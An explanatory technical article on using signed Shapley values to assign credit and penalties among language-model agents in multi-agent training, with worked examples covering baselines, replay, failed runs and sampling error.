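# Negative Shapley credit as a penalty for harmful agents in multi-agent systems

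## Shapley credit and when it falls below zero

In a multi-agent system, several AI agents work on one task. Each agent is usually a language model with its own role and tools, and the agents exchange messages. An evaluator gives their joint result a single score. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to that score. One solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in *A value for n-person games* (1953). It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups divide what they earn jointly. The Shapley value gives each member a share of the joint outcome, and this share can be negative if the member's presence tends to make the outcome worse.

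*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) proposes using these negative shares as an explicit penalty when training teams of language-model agents. The paper is theoretical and leaves experiments to later work.

### One score for many agents

The simplest way to train a team is to give every agent the team's score as its reward. Suppose a team of three agents answers questions about a company's data. A Planner breaks each question into steps, a Database agent writes and runs the queries, and a Reviewer checks and edits the draft answer, but its edits spoil good answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full team scores 0.4, while the Planner and the Database agent would score 1.0 without the Reviewer. A shared reward gives all three agents 0.4, including the Reviewer, whose edits lowered the team's score by 0.6. He, Cai and colleagues (2026)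 observe in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* that a shared reward hides what each agent contributed, because it is the same for every agent.

In policy-gradient training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and an optimizer adjusts the model so that attempts with higher rewards become more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. Most of these methods use an attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of comparable attempts. If comparable runs of the team average 0.3, a run that scores 0.4 has an advantage of 0.1, so the optimizer makes the Reviewer's harmful edits in that run more likely, along with the Planner's good steps.

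A shared reward still carries some information about the Reviewer. Over many runs, those in which it leaves the draft alone will score higher on average, and the optimizer can learn from this. But the signal is noisy because the reward also reflects everything else that varied between runs, and longer runs make the problem worse. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that two common training methods, GRPO and REINFORCE, give every token of an attempt the same advantage. This works tolerably for short attempts, but in a long one, a wrong tool call at the third turn receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Uniform credit can also under-reward helpful agents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, gives the example of a critic whose one message,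 a warning that the plan will not work, turns a run of 1,500 steps from failure into success, yet receives the same credit as routine messages.

### Coalitions and marginal contributions

Separating the agents' contributions requires knowing how the team would have scored with only some of its agents. A coalition is any subset of the team's agents, with silence or some other stand-in replacing the rest. The coalition score v(S) is the score the system gets when only the agents in coalition S are active. N is the full team, so v(N) is the score it actually earned. A team of three has eight coalitions, including the empty one, whose score is zero here.

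In the example, the Planner alone scores 0.5, the Database agent alone scores 0.5, and the two together score 1.0. The Reviewer scores 0 alone and multiplies the score of any team it joins by 0.4. So the Planner with the Reviewer scores 0.2, the Database agent with the Reviewer also scores 0.2, and all three together score 0.4. (Yang and colleagues use a similar trio, with an Analyst in the third seat.)

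An agent's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in score when the agent joins it. This varies with the coalition. The Reviewer changes nothing when it joins the empty team, lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.2 when it joins the Planner (a contribution of -0.3), and lowers it from 1.0 to 0.4 when it joins the other two agents together (a contribution of -0.6). The Planner contributes 0.5 if the Reviewer is absent, but only 0.2 if the Reviewer is already there and undermines its work. No single one of these numbers is obviously the right measure of an agent's overall contribution.

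An agent's Shapley credit is the average amount it adds when it joins the team, taken over every order in which the agents could join one at a time. Three agents, for example, can join in six orders.

| Joining order | Planner | Database | Reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, Database, Reviewer | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.6 | 0.4 |
| Planner, Reviewer, Database | 0.5 | 0.2 | -0.3 | 0.4 |
| Database, Planner, Reviewer | 0.5 | 0.5 | -0.6 | 0.4 |
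| Database, Reviewer, Planner | 0.2 | 0.5 | -0.3 | 0.4 |
| Reviewer, Planner, Database | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Reviewer, Database, Planner | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley credit) | 0.35 | 0.35 | -0.3 | 0.4 |

The bottom row gives each agent's Shapley credit. The Reviewer's is -0.3, and an agent with negative Shapley credit is called net-harmful. The Reviewer lowers the full team's reward by 0.6, but its credit is half that because the average also covers smaller teams, in which it does less damage. A training method that rewards agents with signed credit (credit used with its sign) would give the Reviewer -0.3, where a shared reward gives it 0.4. The other two agents' rewards would change only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.35 each.

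### The formula

Neyman (2001), in *Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players*, writes the average over orders as a formula. For a team of n agents, the credit φ of agent i is

φ(i) = (1 / n!) × Σ [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

where the sum runs over all n! joining orders and P is the set of agents that come before i in the order at hand. The number of orders grows very fast: 6 for three agents, 120 for five, and more than 3.6 million for ten. But many orders repeat the same comparison. In the table, the first and third rows both have the Reviewer joining the Planner and the Database agent, and the contribution is -0.6 both times. Grouping the orders by the coalition that the agent joins gives the more usual form:

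φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the agents in S come before i in a random order, as MathWorld's *Shapley Value* explains. Of the n! possible orders, |S|!(n − |S| − 1)! satisfy this condition, because the agents in S can be arranged in |S|! ways before i and the remaining agents in (n − |S| − 1)! ways after it. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described the value as a measure of a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

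With three agents, the weight is 1/3 for joining the empty team, 1/6 for joining each single agent and 1/3 for joining the other two together. The Reviewer's credit is then

(1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × −0.3) + (1/6 × −0.3) + (1/3 × −0.6) = −0.3

and the Planner's is

(1/3 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.35

Every coalition size has the same total weight, so individual coalitions do not all count equally, even though they are "formed at random". In a large team, joining nobody and joining everybody else each count for far more than joining any one medium-sized coalition.

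### The four axioms

The argument for averaging over orders is that no other rule meets four conditions at once.

The first is efficiency, which means that the credits add up to the full team's score, v(N), or to v(N) minus the empty team's score if that is not zero. As the last column of the table shows, the contributions in any one order total v(N), because each agent starts from the score that the previous agent left. The credits are averages of these contributions over all orders, so they also total v(N). In training, this property is also called credit conservation. It still holds when one agent's credit is negative, so the other agents' credits then add up to more than the team's score. The Planner and the Database agent together receive 0.70, and the Reviewer's -0.3 brings the total down to the team's 0.4.

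Symmetry requires equal credit for agents that can be swapped without changing any coalition's score. The Planner and the Database agent do different work but meet this condition, so both get 0.35. The null-player axiom gives zero credit to an agent that never changes any coalition's score. A Reviewer that scored 0 alone and passed on every draft unchanged would be a null player.

Under additivity, if an evaluator grades accuracy and clarity separately and adds the two grades, an agent's credit for the total must equal its credit for accuracy plus its credit for clarity. A developer can likewise compute credits for each task and average them to get the credits for the average score.

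Shapley's paper had three axioms, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* presents as symmetry, additivity and a version of efficiency that applies to any group containing everyone who affects the score. Adding a null player to such a group does not change its score, so this version of efficiency also forces the null player's share to be zero. Most modern accounts list efficiency and the null-player condition separately and so count four axioms.

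The proof that only one rule satisfies the axioms starts by writing any set of coalition scores as a sum of simple games. In each simple game, the team earns a fixed amount, positive or negative, if every member of a particular group is present, and nothing otherwise. Agents outside the group are null players and get zero. Agents inside it are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency force an equal split. By additivity, each agent's credit in the original game must be the sum of its credits in the simple games. The argument doesn't require the amounts to be positive, so the axioms support negative credits as firmly as positive ones.

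Shapley values rest on assumptions that Shapley stated. One is that value is objective and transferable, which is easy to accept for a score that a training program can divide in any way. Another is that a single number for each coalition adequately represents the situation. This is harder to accept for a team of language models, because the team can score differently each time it runs, and the score of a partial team depends on what replaces the missing agents.

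### When a credit can be negative

A Shapley credit is a weighted average of an agent's marginal contributions, and all the weights are positive. If an agent never lowers the score of any coalition it joins, its credit therefore cannot be negative. A game is called monotone if this holds for every agent, meaning that a coalition never scores less than any smaller coalition it contains. *LandscapeSHAP* (2026), which applies Shapley values to the analysis of shapes in data, uses this argument to show that its basic games cannot produce negative credits. Negative credits do appear in the paper when a linear model processes the same data, and they come from the model's coefficients.

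So an agent's credit can be negative only if it damages at least one coalition. But an agent can damage some coalitions and still have positive credit. If the Reviewer scored 1.0 working alone and every other coalition score stayed the same, its credit would be 1/3 − 0.3, or about 0.03, even though adding it to the rest of the team would still lower the score from 1.0 to 0.4.

Shapley credit can penalize a harmful agent only if the harm can lower the team's score. He and colleagues study teams whose joint answer is the union of their members' claims. Suppose there are four true findings to report and the team has made four claims, three of them true. Another agent then adds a false claim. Recall, the share of true findings that the team reported, stays at 0.75. Extra claims can never lower recall, so the game is monotone, and an agent that contributes only false claims gets a credit of exactly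 zero. The F1 score also penalizes false claims, so it falls from 0.75 to about 0.67. Under F1, the same agent gets negative credit.

Shapley credit also has a lower limit. *Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), which treats the parts of a neural network as players and notes that adding a part can reduce accuracy, proves that no Shapley value falls below −(n − 1)/n when scores lie between 0 and 1. An agent joins first in 1/n of the possible orders, and there it cannot lower the score because an empty team already scores 0. In all other orders, it can lower the score by at most 1. For a team of three, the limit is about −0.67. A Reviewer would reach it if every non-empty team without it scored 1 and every team with it scored 0.

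### Leave-one-out credit

Computing the formula exactly requires the score of every coalition. Yang and colleagues count 2^n coalitions for n agents, which is 8 for three agents and 1,024 for ten. Leave-one-out credit, the full team's score minus its score without the agent, takes much less computation because it needs only one extra run per agent. The idea is older than language-model teams. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes difference rewards, which are based on each agent's marginal contribution to the team, as one of the established approaches in multi-agent learning.

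The two kinds of credit are easy to confuse because some methods named after Shapley compute the one that needs less computation. SHARP, the training method of *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), starts from the Shapley formula but sets a worker agent's credit to the score of a run minus the score of the same run with that agent masked out. The paper presents this as an approximation. It uses only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley formula averages, the one in which the agent joins last.

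Leave-one-out credit measures how the full team's score would change if a developer removed one agent and kept the others. In the example, the Reviewer's leave-one-out credit is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6, twice its Shapley credit. The Planner and the Database agent each get 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. All three signs agree with the Shapley credits, but the amounts add up to −0.2, so they do not divide the team's score of 0.4.

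## Defining the score and the absent agent

The Shapley credits in the example add up to the team's score of 0.4, but only because the empty team scores 0. If the empty team has some other score, v(∅), the credits add up to v(N) − v(∅). The intermediate scores cancel in every joining order, as they do in this one, where P, D and R are the Planner, the Database agent and the Reviewer:

[v(P) − v(∅)] + [v(P,D) − v(P)] + [v(P,D,R) − v(P,D)] = v(N) − v(∅)

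Yang and colleagues define v(S) for a language-model team as the score when a fixed baseline policy replaces every agent outside S, so v(∅) is the score of a team made up entirely of stand-ins. They state that the credits sum to the outcome, which is true if the stand-ins are silent and a missing answer scores 0. But they also allow the baseline to be a frozen reference model, a language model that training no longer changes. A team of those may answer many questions correctly, in which case the credits sum to less than the outcome.

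Suppose the all-baseline team scores 0.5. The real Planner and the real Database agent each add 0.1 to the score of any team they join, and the real Reviewer subtracts 0.3. The real team then scores 0.4, and the credits are 0.1, 0.1 and −0.3. They add up to −0.1, which is the difference between the two teams' scores, rather than to the real team's full score of 0.4.

A developer who wants the credits to total 0.4 could set v(∅) to 0. He et al. do this without harm because they represent absence by leaving out a member's claims, and a team with no claims has nothing to score. With capable stand-ins, however, it distorts the credits. Each agent joins the empty team in 1/n of the orders, so with three agents, lowering v(∅) from 0.5 to 0 raises every credit by 0.5/3, or about 0.17. The Reviewer's penalty shrinks from −0.30 to −0.13, and an agent identical to its own stand-in gets 0.17 instead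 of 0. Keeping v(∅) as measured and recording it next to the credits is safer.

### What stands in for an absent agent

A credit compares an agent with its stand-in, so whether the agent is helpful or net-harmful can depend on the stand-in chosen. For example, a smaller team with only the Planner and the Database agent answers correctly whenever the query is right, which is 70% of the time. Suppose any stand-in model plans as well as the real Planner, so only the quality of the queries differs.

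| Stand-in | All-baseline score | Planner | Database | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.7 |
| Weaker model, 50% of queries right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Stronger reference model, 80% of queries right | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The real team scores 0.7 in every row. In the last row, the Database agent is net-harmful although most of its queries are right. Its negative credit means that the reference model would do better in its place, but does not show whether the team would do better without a Database agent.

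Yang and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. A stand-in that is too weak, such as one that produces random output, makes specialists look more valuable than they are, while one that is too strong or comes from the wrong domain can hide real contributions. They suggest giving each role a null agent whose output is valid but empty, such as a Database agent that always returns an empty table or a Planner whose step does nothing. For specialists, they suggest a weaker model of the same type, so that a large chemistry model gets credit only for what it adds to a small one. A hybrid would use simple defaults, such as a standard SQL query or a template summary. They leave the choice between these options for future work.

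The difference between silence and a null agent matters most for whichever agent speaks last. In the example from the previous section, the Reviewer multiplies the team's score by 0.4, and its credit is −0.3. That calculation assumes that the draft goes out unedited when the Reviewer is absent. If the Reviewer is the agent that submits the answer and its stand-in is silent, no answer goes out, and every team without the Reviewer scores 0. The full team still scores 0.4, and each pair that includes the Reviewer still scores 0.2. The Reviewer's credit is then

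(1/6 × 0.2) + (1/6 × 0.2) + (1/3 × 0.4) = 0.2

and the other two agents get 0.1 each. The most harmful agent in the team now has the highest credit, because it controls the only way out. A null Reviewer that passes the draft on unchanged avoids this.

Some roles have no natural null agent. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train a Thinker, which reasons about a problem, and a Solver, which gives the answer. They remove the Thinker by having the Solver answer from the question alone. Removing the Solver would leave no answer, so the Solver's reward combines the team's result with the Solver's result when working alone.

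A frozen reference model has a different weakness when training starts from that same model. Each agent is at first identical to its stand-in, so all coalitions have the same expected score and every expected credit is zero. A Reviewer that spoils good answers from the start gets no penalty, because its stand-in spoils them just as often. This baseline measures change since the freeze, which can be useful for tracking progress, but it misses harm that was already there.

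This choice can have a large effect on the scores. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021), which studies reinforcement learning in simple games, compares three stand-ins for an absent player: doing nothing, acting at random and copying the action of a random other player. Players that moved at random did damage of their own, for example by stripping trees of all their apples so that the trees died. In one comparison, the Shapley values under "do nothing" and under copied actions differed by 73.1 reward units on average, while those under random and copied actions differed by 20.5. The paper concludes that doing nothing is the most faithful stand-in. However, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), which covers the use of Shapley values to explain a model's predictions, warns that the baseline heavily influences the results and that an uninformative, or neutral, baseline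 may not exist.

A null agent that leaves the work unchanged seems the best default for a penalty aimed at harm. A negative credit then means that the agent being scored tends to do worse than if it had done nothing.

### Replaying a run or masking messages

After choosing a stand-in, the developer still has to produce the run that would have happened without the agent. Yang and colleagues start from the recorded run and keep every message before the removed agent's first turn. From then on, the remaining agents generate new messages with the same random seeds, and the baseline output replaces the removed agent's. If several agents are absent, the new part begins at the earliest of their first turns. This takes little compute when the removed agent speaks late. For example, removing a Reviewer that speaks only at the end leaves the plan and the query results unchanged.

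Masking takes even less computation. The developer hides the agent's messages but leaves the other agents' replies unchanged. SHARP, the training method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*, masks one worker and preserves the environment, the other agents and their interactions. In the paper's examples, the planner then writes a new final answer without the masked result. In one example, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A search agent reported that no formal parties existed yet. With that report masked, the planner reasoned that Thomas Jefferson, the governor, was closest to the Democratic-Republicans. The paper presents the search agent as harmful, even though its report was historically sound. The report lowered the score because the evaluator expected a different answer, and any such flaw in the evaluator carries over into the Shapley credit.

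Masking misses harm that an agent does by persuading others. Suppose the Reviewer comments that the sales table already excludes refunds, which is false. The Planner changes its plan, the Database agent runs the wrong query, and the team scores 0.4. Masking the comment leaves the wrong plan and the wrong query in place, so the score stays at 0.4 and the Reviewer's leave-one-out credit is 0. If the other agents instead rerun the task from just before the comment, the Planner keeps its original plan and the team scores 1.0. The leave-one-out credit is then −0.6. Masking can also overstate how much a helpful agent matters. Without query results, the Planner might have written the query itself, but masking keeps its original actions fixed.

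*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how far a run departs from its log after such a change. In experiments with single agents fixing software bugs, Gonuguntla replaced the model with another one 30% or 70% of the way through a run and let the run continue. After an early swap, only 3% to 8% of the later steps in the old log still matched what happened, and about three quarters of these runs diverged at the next action. Predictions that relied on old logs were wrong in all five cases where success was at stake. Five cases is a small sample, and swapping a model is different from removing a teammate, but masking relies on the same assumption as those predictions, that the rest of the log would have happened anyway.

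If the agents share files or a memory, a rerun has to reset these as well as regenerate the messages. If the Reviewer overwrote a table in the original run and the rerun uses the same disk, the Database agent reads the damaged table even in the teams without the Reviewer. Those teams then score badly too, so the Reviewer appears to have done little harm. Gonuguntla avoided this by starting each branch in a fresh container and repeating all the commands that came before the swap. Of the 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% gave the same return code as in the original run.

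*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) states that restarting from a recorded point is exact, apart from random variation, if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. For a team with tools, this includes the inputs, outputs, versions and side effects of tool calls, the contents of persistent memory and the decisions about which agent speaks. A random component can be drawn again instead of recorded. If anything relevant is neither recorded nor redrawn, the paper offers no guarantee. Even with a perfect record of one run, a developer must decide how to handle notes that the Reviewer saved in earlier runs. The developer can treat them as part of the starting point, so that no agent's score includes their effect, or delete them whenever the Reviewer is absent.

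Chen and colleagues also identify a problem with removing agents, however it is done. A missing message changes what later agents read, which shifts the credit by an amount that more reruns do not reduce. The shift is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that point, so it does not affect comparisons between those messages. But it varies from one point in the run to another, which matters when comparing agents. For Shapley credit, part of this shift is what the developer wants to know, the effect of having the agent there at all. Another part may just be confusion, as when a Planner waits for a review that never comes. One check is to replace a message with neutral text of the same length. *Wrong but Useful* (2026) applies this check to messages with wrong answers that had nevertheless helped a team. They beat the neutral text by 20 percentage points, so their benefit did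 not come merely from filling the space.

Fixed seeds do not make the reruns identical. The same seed gives different text once the prompt changes, and the text can differ even when the prompt stays the same. Gonuguntla's control runs restarted the same model with no swap and with random sampling turned off. One model still diverged from its log more than 90% of the time and another, on a different serving set-up, about half the time. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) finds that feeding a recorded text back into a model, instead of resuming from its saved internal state, changes many credit estimates for single tokens. Most of the changes cross zero without a full reversal of sign, and they roughly cancel on average. A developer should therefore also rerun the full team from the same point and compare each smaller team with that rerun.

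### Failed runs

Suppose now that the Planner and the Database agent always succeed together, that neither can succeed without the other, and that the Reviewer blocks any success. The two of them alone score 1, and every other team scores 0, including the full one. The Reviewer lowers the score only when it joins last, which has a weight of 1/3. The Planner raises it only when it joins the Database agent alone, with a weight of 1/6, and the same is true of the Database agent with respect to the Planner. The credits are

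Planner: 1/6 × 1 = 1/6

Database: 1/6 × 1 = 1/6

Reviewer: 1/3 × (0 − 1) = −1/3

Yang and colleagues would not compute these credits, because they use Shapley credit only for successful runs. They count a score of 0 as failure and any higher score as success. They argue that the credits in a failed run must sum to zero, which blurs responsibility and risks penalizing attempts at repair along with the errors.

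The example does not support the first half of this argument. The credits must sum to zero, but that limits only their total, and they still single out the Reviewer. As for the second half, an agent whose repairs merely fail is not penalized, because it lowers no coalition's score. But an agent that makes both errors and repairs gets a single number for all its messages, and Yang and colleagues have a point about that case.

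They have a stronger case when no coalition succeeds. Suppose the Reviewer is harmless and the Database agent writes a wrong query. With silent stand-ins, no coalition can succeed, because the real Database agent fails and a silent one returns nothing. Every coalition scores 0, so every agent's credit is 0.

However, this problem comes from the stand-in used for absent agents. If the stand-in is a reference model that can do all three jobs, every team with the real Database agent scores 0 and every team without it scores 1. The Database agent's credit is then −1, and the other two agents get 0. The total is v(N) − v(∅) = 0 − 1 = −1, which is negative because a team made up entirely of stand-ins succeeds where the real team fails.

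*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) builds this idea into the score by dividing the gap between the team's best achievable performance and its actual performance among the agents. A coalition's value is how much the team would improve if the coalition's agents behaved optimally and the others did not change. In the wrong-query example, the gap is 1 and the Database agent gets all the blame. Nobody knows the optimal behavior of a language-model team, so a developer would have to approximate it with a stronger model or a verified solution. The paper also identifies a flaw in Shapley blame. An agent can receive more blame after switching to a policy that improves the team's performance.

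### The first-error route

For failed runs, Yang and colleagues propose finding the first harmful message. A judge, which can be a set of automatic checks or a language model, reads the run up to each message and decides whether it is still on track. They blame the first message at which the verdict changes to "error". A second judge then labels each later message as either helping the run recover or continuing the failure. OmegaPRM, an earlier method for single models, marks everything after the first error as invalid, which would penalize agents that try to fix it.

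A preference pair contains the harmful message and a better alternative, both following the same conversation up to the error. The alternative can come from a corrected edit, a similar successful run, a person or a language model. Preference training then makes the better message more likely relative to the harmful one.

This route identifies a specific message and works even when every coalition fails. It also takes little computation. A developer can find an error among 64 messages with about six calls to the judge by repeatedly halving the run, while exact Shapley credit for three agents requires up to eight team scores, most of them from new runs.

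The halving is reliable only if the verdict stays at "error" after the first mistake, but Yang and colleagues explicitly allow for repairs. Take a run of eight messages in which message 2 contains an error, message 3 repairs it and message 7 contains another error that nobody repairs. The search checks the run up to message 4, finds it on track and moves to the second half. It ends at message 7, although by definition the first error is message 2. The search arguably gives the better answer here, since message 2 did no lasting damage, but the result depends on where the checks fall.

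*Wrong but Useful* finds messages whose answers are wrong but whose removal makes the team's final answer worse. A judge that looks for mistakes could blame such a message, but rerunning the team without it would show that it helped.

The better alternative in the pair also needs testing. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) compared ways of choosing a single action to replace in failed runs of a small language model in a simulated household. One method let the small model continue from each candidate action and picked the action with the best results. When a larger model's continuations were used instead, the chosen repairs lowered the small model's success probability by 0.25 compared with the first method. On a separate set of failures, the loss was 0.53 when a language model chose repairs only by reading the log. These experiments tested repairs on single agents and did not train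 on them, but they suggest that a fix written by a stronger model may be a poor training example for the agent that has to use it.

The most serious problem is that a tiny change in the team's score can switch it from one route to the other and completely change the training signal. Suppose the Reviewer in the blocked team blocks slightly less, so that the full team scores 0.01 instead of 0. The credits of the Planner and the Database agent rise only from 0.167 to 0.170 each, and the Reviewer's rises from −0.333 to −0.330. But at 0.01 the Reviewer receives a negative reward based on its Shapley credit, while at 0 it receives none, and correcting it depends on whether a judge finds its message and someone supplies a better one.

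With pass/fail scores, the success-only rule excludes every run that scored 0. This includes the clearest cases of harm, in which the system failed but would have succeeded without one of its agents.

Keeping only the successes also makes agents look better than they are. Suppose a team of three succeeds in half its runs and the agent that speaks first has no effect. In a successful run the recorded score is 1, but fresh runs without that agent average 0.5. The agent therefore seems to contribute 0.5 when it joins last, which gives it an average credit of about 0.17. Failed runs would cancel this with an apparent contribution of −0.5, but the rule excludes them. The same bias can hide a mildly harmful agent. Rerunning the full team, as suggested above, removes the bias because the new score can be 0 or 1.

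A developer can therefore compute Shapley credits for failed runs too, and use the first-error search alongside them to find the message responsible or to learn from runs in which every credit is zero.

### The credit ratio

Yang and colleagues also define a credit ratio, which is an agent's credit divided by the team's outcome. They suggest training a small model to predict these ratios from recorded runs, so that the developer does not have to compute Shapley credits every time.

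The ratio of credit to outcome grows without limit in magnitude as the outcome approaches zero. For example, if the full team that the Reviewer blocks scores ε instead of 0, the Reviewer's credit is −(1 − ε)/3 and its ratio is −(1 − ε)/(3ε).

| Full team's score | Reviewer's credit | Reviewer's ratio | Planner's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.200 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | −0.300 | −3 | 2 |
| 0.01 | −0.330 | −33 | 17 |
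| 0.001 | −0.333 | −333 | 167 |

The harm is almost the same in the last three rows, but the ratio is more than a hundred times larger in the last row than in the second. The ratio is undefined when the score is 0. A model trained to predict ratios would mostly fit the few runs that barely succeeded.

The ratio can also reverse the signs of the credits. Yang and colleagues write it both as the credit divided by the sum of all credits and as the credit divided by the outcome, which are equal only if the all-baseline team scores 0. In the example where that team scored 0.5, the credits were 0.1 for the Planner, 0.1 for the Database agent and −0.3 for the Reviewer, with a sum of −0.1. Dividing by this sum gives ratios of −1, −1 and 3, and multiplying those by the outcome of 0.4 gives rewards of −0.4, −0.4 and 1.2. The rewards add up to 0.4, so they pass a check of credit conservation, even though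 they penalize the two helpful agents and give the Reviewer a large reward.

Predicting the credits themselves avoids both problems, because they stay within fixed limits however close the outcome is to zero.

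## Estimating credit well enough to trust its sign

In the examples so far, every coalition score was known. In practice, a developer has to run the coalitions to find their scores, and an estimated credit can have the wrong sign.

An exact calculation needs the scores of all 2^n coalitions, which for twenty agents is more than a million. *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009) introduced a sampling method for larger games, and Yang and colleagues suggest a version of it for language-model teams, called permutation sampling:

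1. Put the agents in a random order, with every order equally likely.
2. Start from the empty team's score, add the agents one at a time in that order, and score the team after each addition.
3. Record each agent's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat this for M random orders and average each agent's M contributions.

The agent's average marginal contribution over M sampled orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley credit, so its errors average to zero over repeated samples. Its standard error, the typical size of its error, is σ/√M, where σ is the standard deviation of the agent's marginal contributions across orders. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many orders.

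Suppose an agent's true credit is −0.02 and its contributions have a standard deviation of 0.3. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so an interval centered on −0.02 excludes zero only if

1.96 × 0.3 / √M < 0.02

which requires 865 orders. Even this is optimistic. The estimate will land closer to zero than −0.02 about half the time, and the interval then includes zero. For an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero, the developer needs about 1,766 orders.

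Severe harm is much easier to detect. The Reviewer in the first example has a credit of −0.3, and its contributions have a standard deviation of about 0.24. Ten orders typically give an interval from about −0.45 to −0.15.

With few agents, scoring every coalition can take fewer runs than sampling orders. Each sampled order needs n − 1 new scores, because the empty team and the full team are the same in every order. For ten agents, 865 orders take about 7,800 runs if the developer does not reuse scores, while there are only 1,024 coalitions. If each coalition always gets the same score, sampling 865 orders takes fewer runs than scoring every coalition only with 14 or more agents.

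### Error bounds

The figure of 865 assumes that averages of many contributions follow a normal distribution. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2013) notes that this is guaranteed only as the number of orders goes to infinity. The approximation can fail badly when harm is rare but severe. If an agent does nothing in 99% of orders and lowers the score by 1 in the rest, its credit is −0.01. A sample of 100 orders will miss the harm 37% of the time, and the estimated interval will then have zero width.

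Maleki and colleagues derive two sample-size formulas that hold for any finite number of orders. For an allowed error of ε and a probability δ of exceeding it, Chebyshev's inequality gives σ²/(δε²) orders, where σ² is the variance of the contributions. Hoeffding's inequality gives r² ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) orders and requires only the range of the contributions, r. The table applies both formulas to the credit of −0.02.

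| Basis for the sample size | What the developer must know | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | Standard deviation of 0.3 | 865 |
| Chebyshev's inequality | Standard deviation of 0.3 | 4,500 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | Contributions between −1 and 1 | 18,445 |

The two guarantees cover the worst possible distributions, so most teams will need fewer orders than the guarantees require. But the developer rarely knows the true standard deviation in advance, and an estimate from a small pilot can miss rare harm.

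Stratified sampling can reduce the error by grouping coalitions by size, estimating the agent's average contribution within each group and averaging the results. This helps when contributions vary more between sizes than within them. In *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues found average gains of around 30% when they chose the number of samples in each group optimally. The method suits a developer who is checking one suspected agent. It can lose its advantage for a whole team, because sampling each agent separately takes two runs per contribution, while adding agents one at a time in a random order gives a contribution for every agent at about one run each.

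### Ranking agents and finding the sign

Yang and colleagues write that a few hundred samples are enough to rank agents stably. They report no experiment on this, but the claim is plausible for agents whose credits are far apart. Even if it is true, a few hundred samples may be too few to determine the sign of each agent's credit.

Suppose three agents in a large team have credits of 0.30, 0.15 and −0.02, and each agent's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.3. With 300 orders, the standard error is about 0.017. The gaps between the agents' credits are many times larger, so the ranking will almost always be right. But the third agent's credit is only slightly more than one standard error below zero, so about one estimate in eight will be positive.

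The signs of credits can also be clear before their ranking is. Two agents with credits of −0.30 and −0.31 are clearly harmful after a few dozen orders, but finding out which is worse takes thousands. A developer needs the ranking to remove the weakest agent, but not to apply a signed penalty, which depends on each credit's distance from zero.

### Why the sum check misses wrong signs

In permutation sampling, the estimated credits add up to v(N) − v(∅) after a single order, however bad the estimates are, because the intermediate scores cancel within every order. Checking this sum is a natural test of an implementation, but it doesn't show whether the individual credits are accurate.

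In the version of the first example where the Reviewer scores 1.0 alone and every other coalition score is unchanged, the true credits are about 0.18 for the Planner, 0.18 for the Database agent and 0.03 for the Reviewer.

| Orders sampled | Planner | Database | Reviewer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer, Planner, Database | −0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Planner, Database, Reviewer | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.40 |
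| Average of the two | −0.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| All six orders | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

The first order makes the Planner look very harmful, the second does the same to the Reviewer, and their average still gives the Planner the wrong sign. The credits sum to 0.40 in all three cases. Checking the sum can catch bookkeeping mistakes, such as using two different scores for the same team within one order, but it can't catch a wrong sign, because errors in the credits always add up to zero across the team.

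### Noise in the runs

So far, the only source of error has been the choice of orders. Language-model teams add another, because the same coalition can succeed in one run and fail in the next. Even scoring all eight coalitions of a three-agent team then no longer gives exact credit. If the scores in the first example are success rates and the developer runs each coalition once, the Reviewer's credit of −0.3 has a standard error of 0.22, and a 95% interval would include zero. With ten runs of each coalition, the standard error falls to 0.07.

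Sampling needs more orders for the same reason. A pass/fail score has a variance of at most 0.25, so the difference between two independent runs has a variance of at most 0.5. In the worked case, the variance between orders is 0.3² = 0.09. Adding the variance from the runs raises the number of orders needed from 865 to as many as 5,667.

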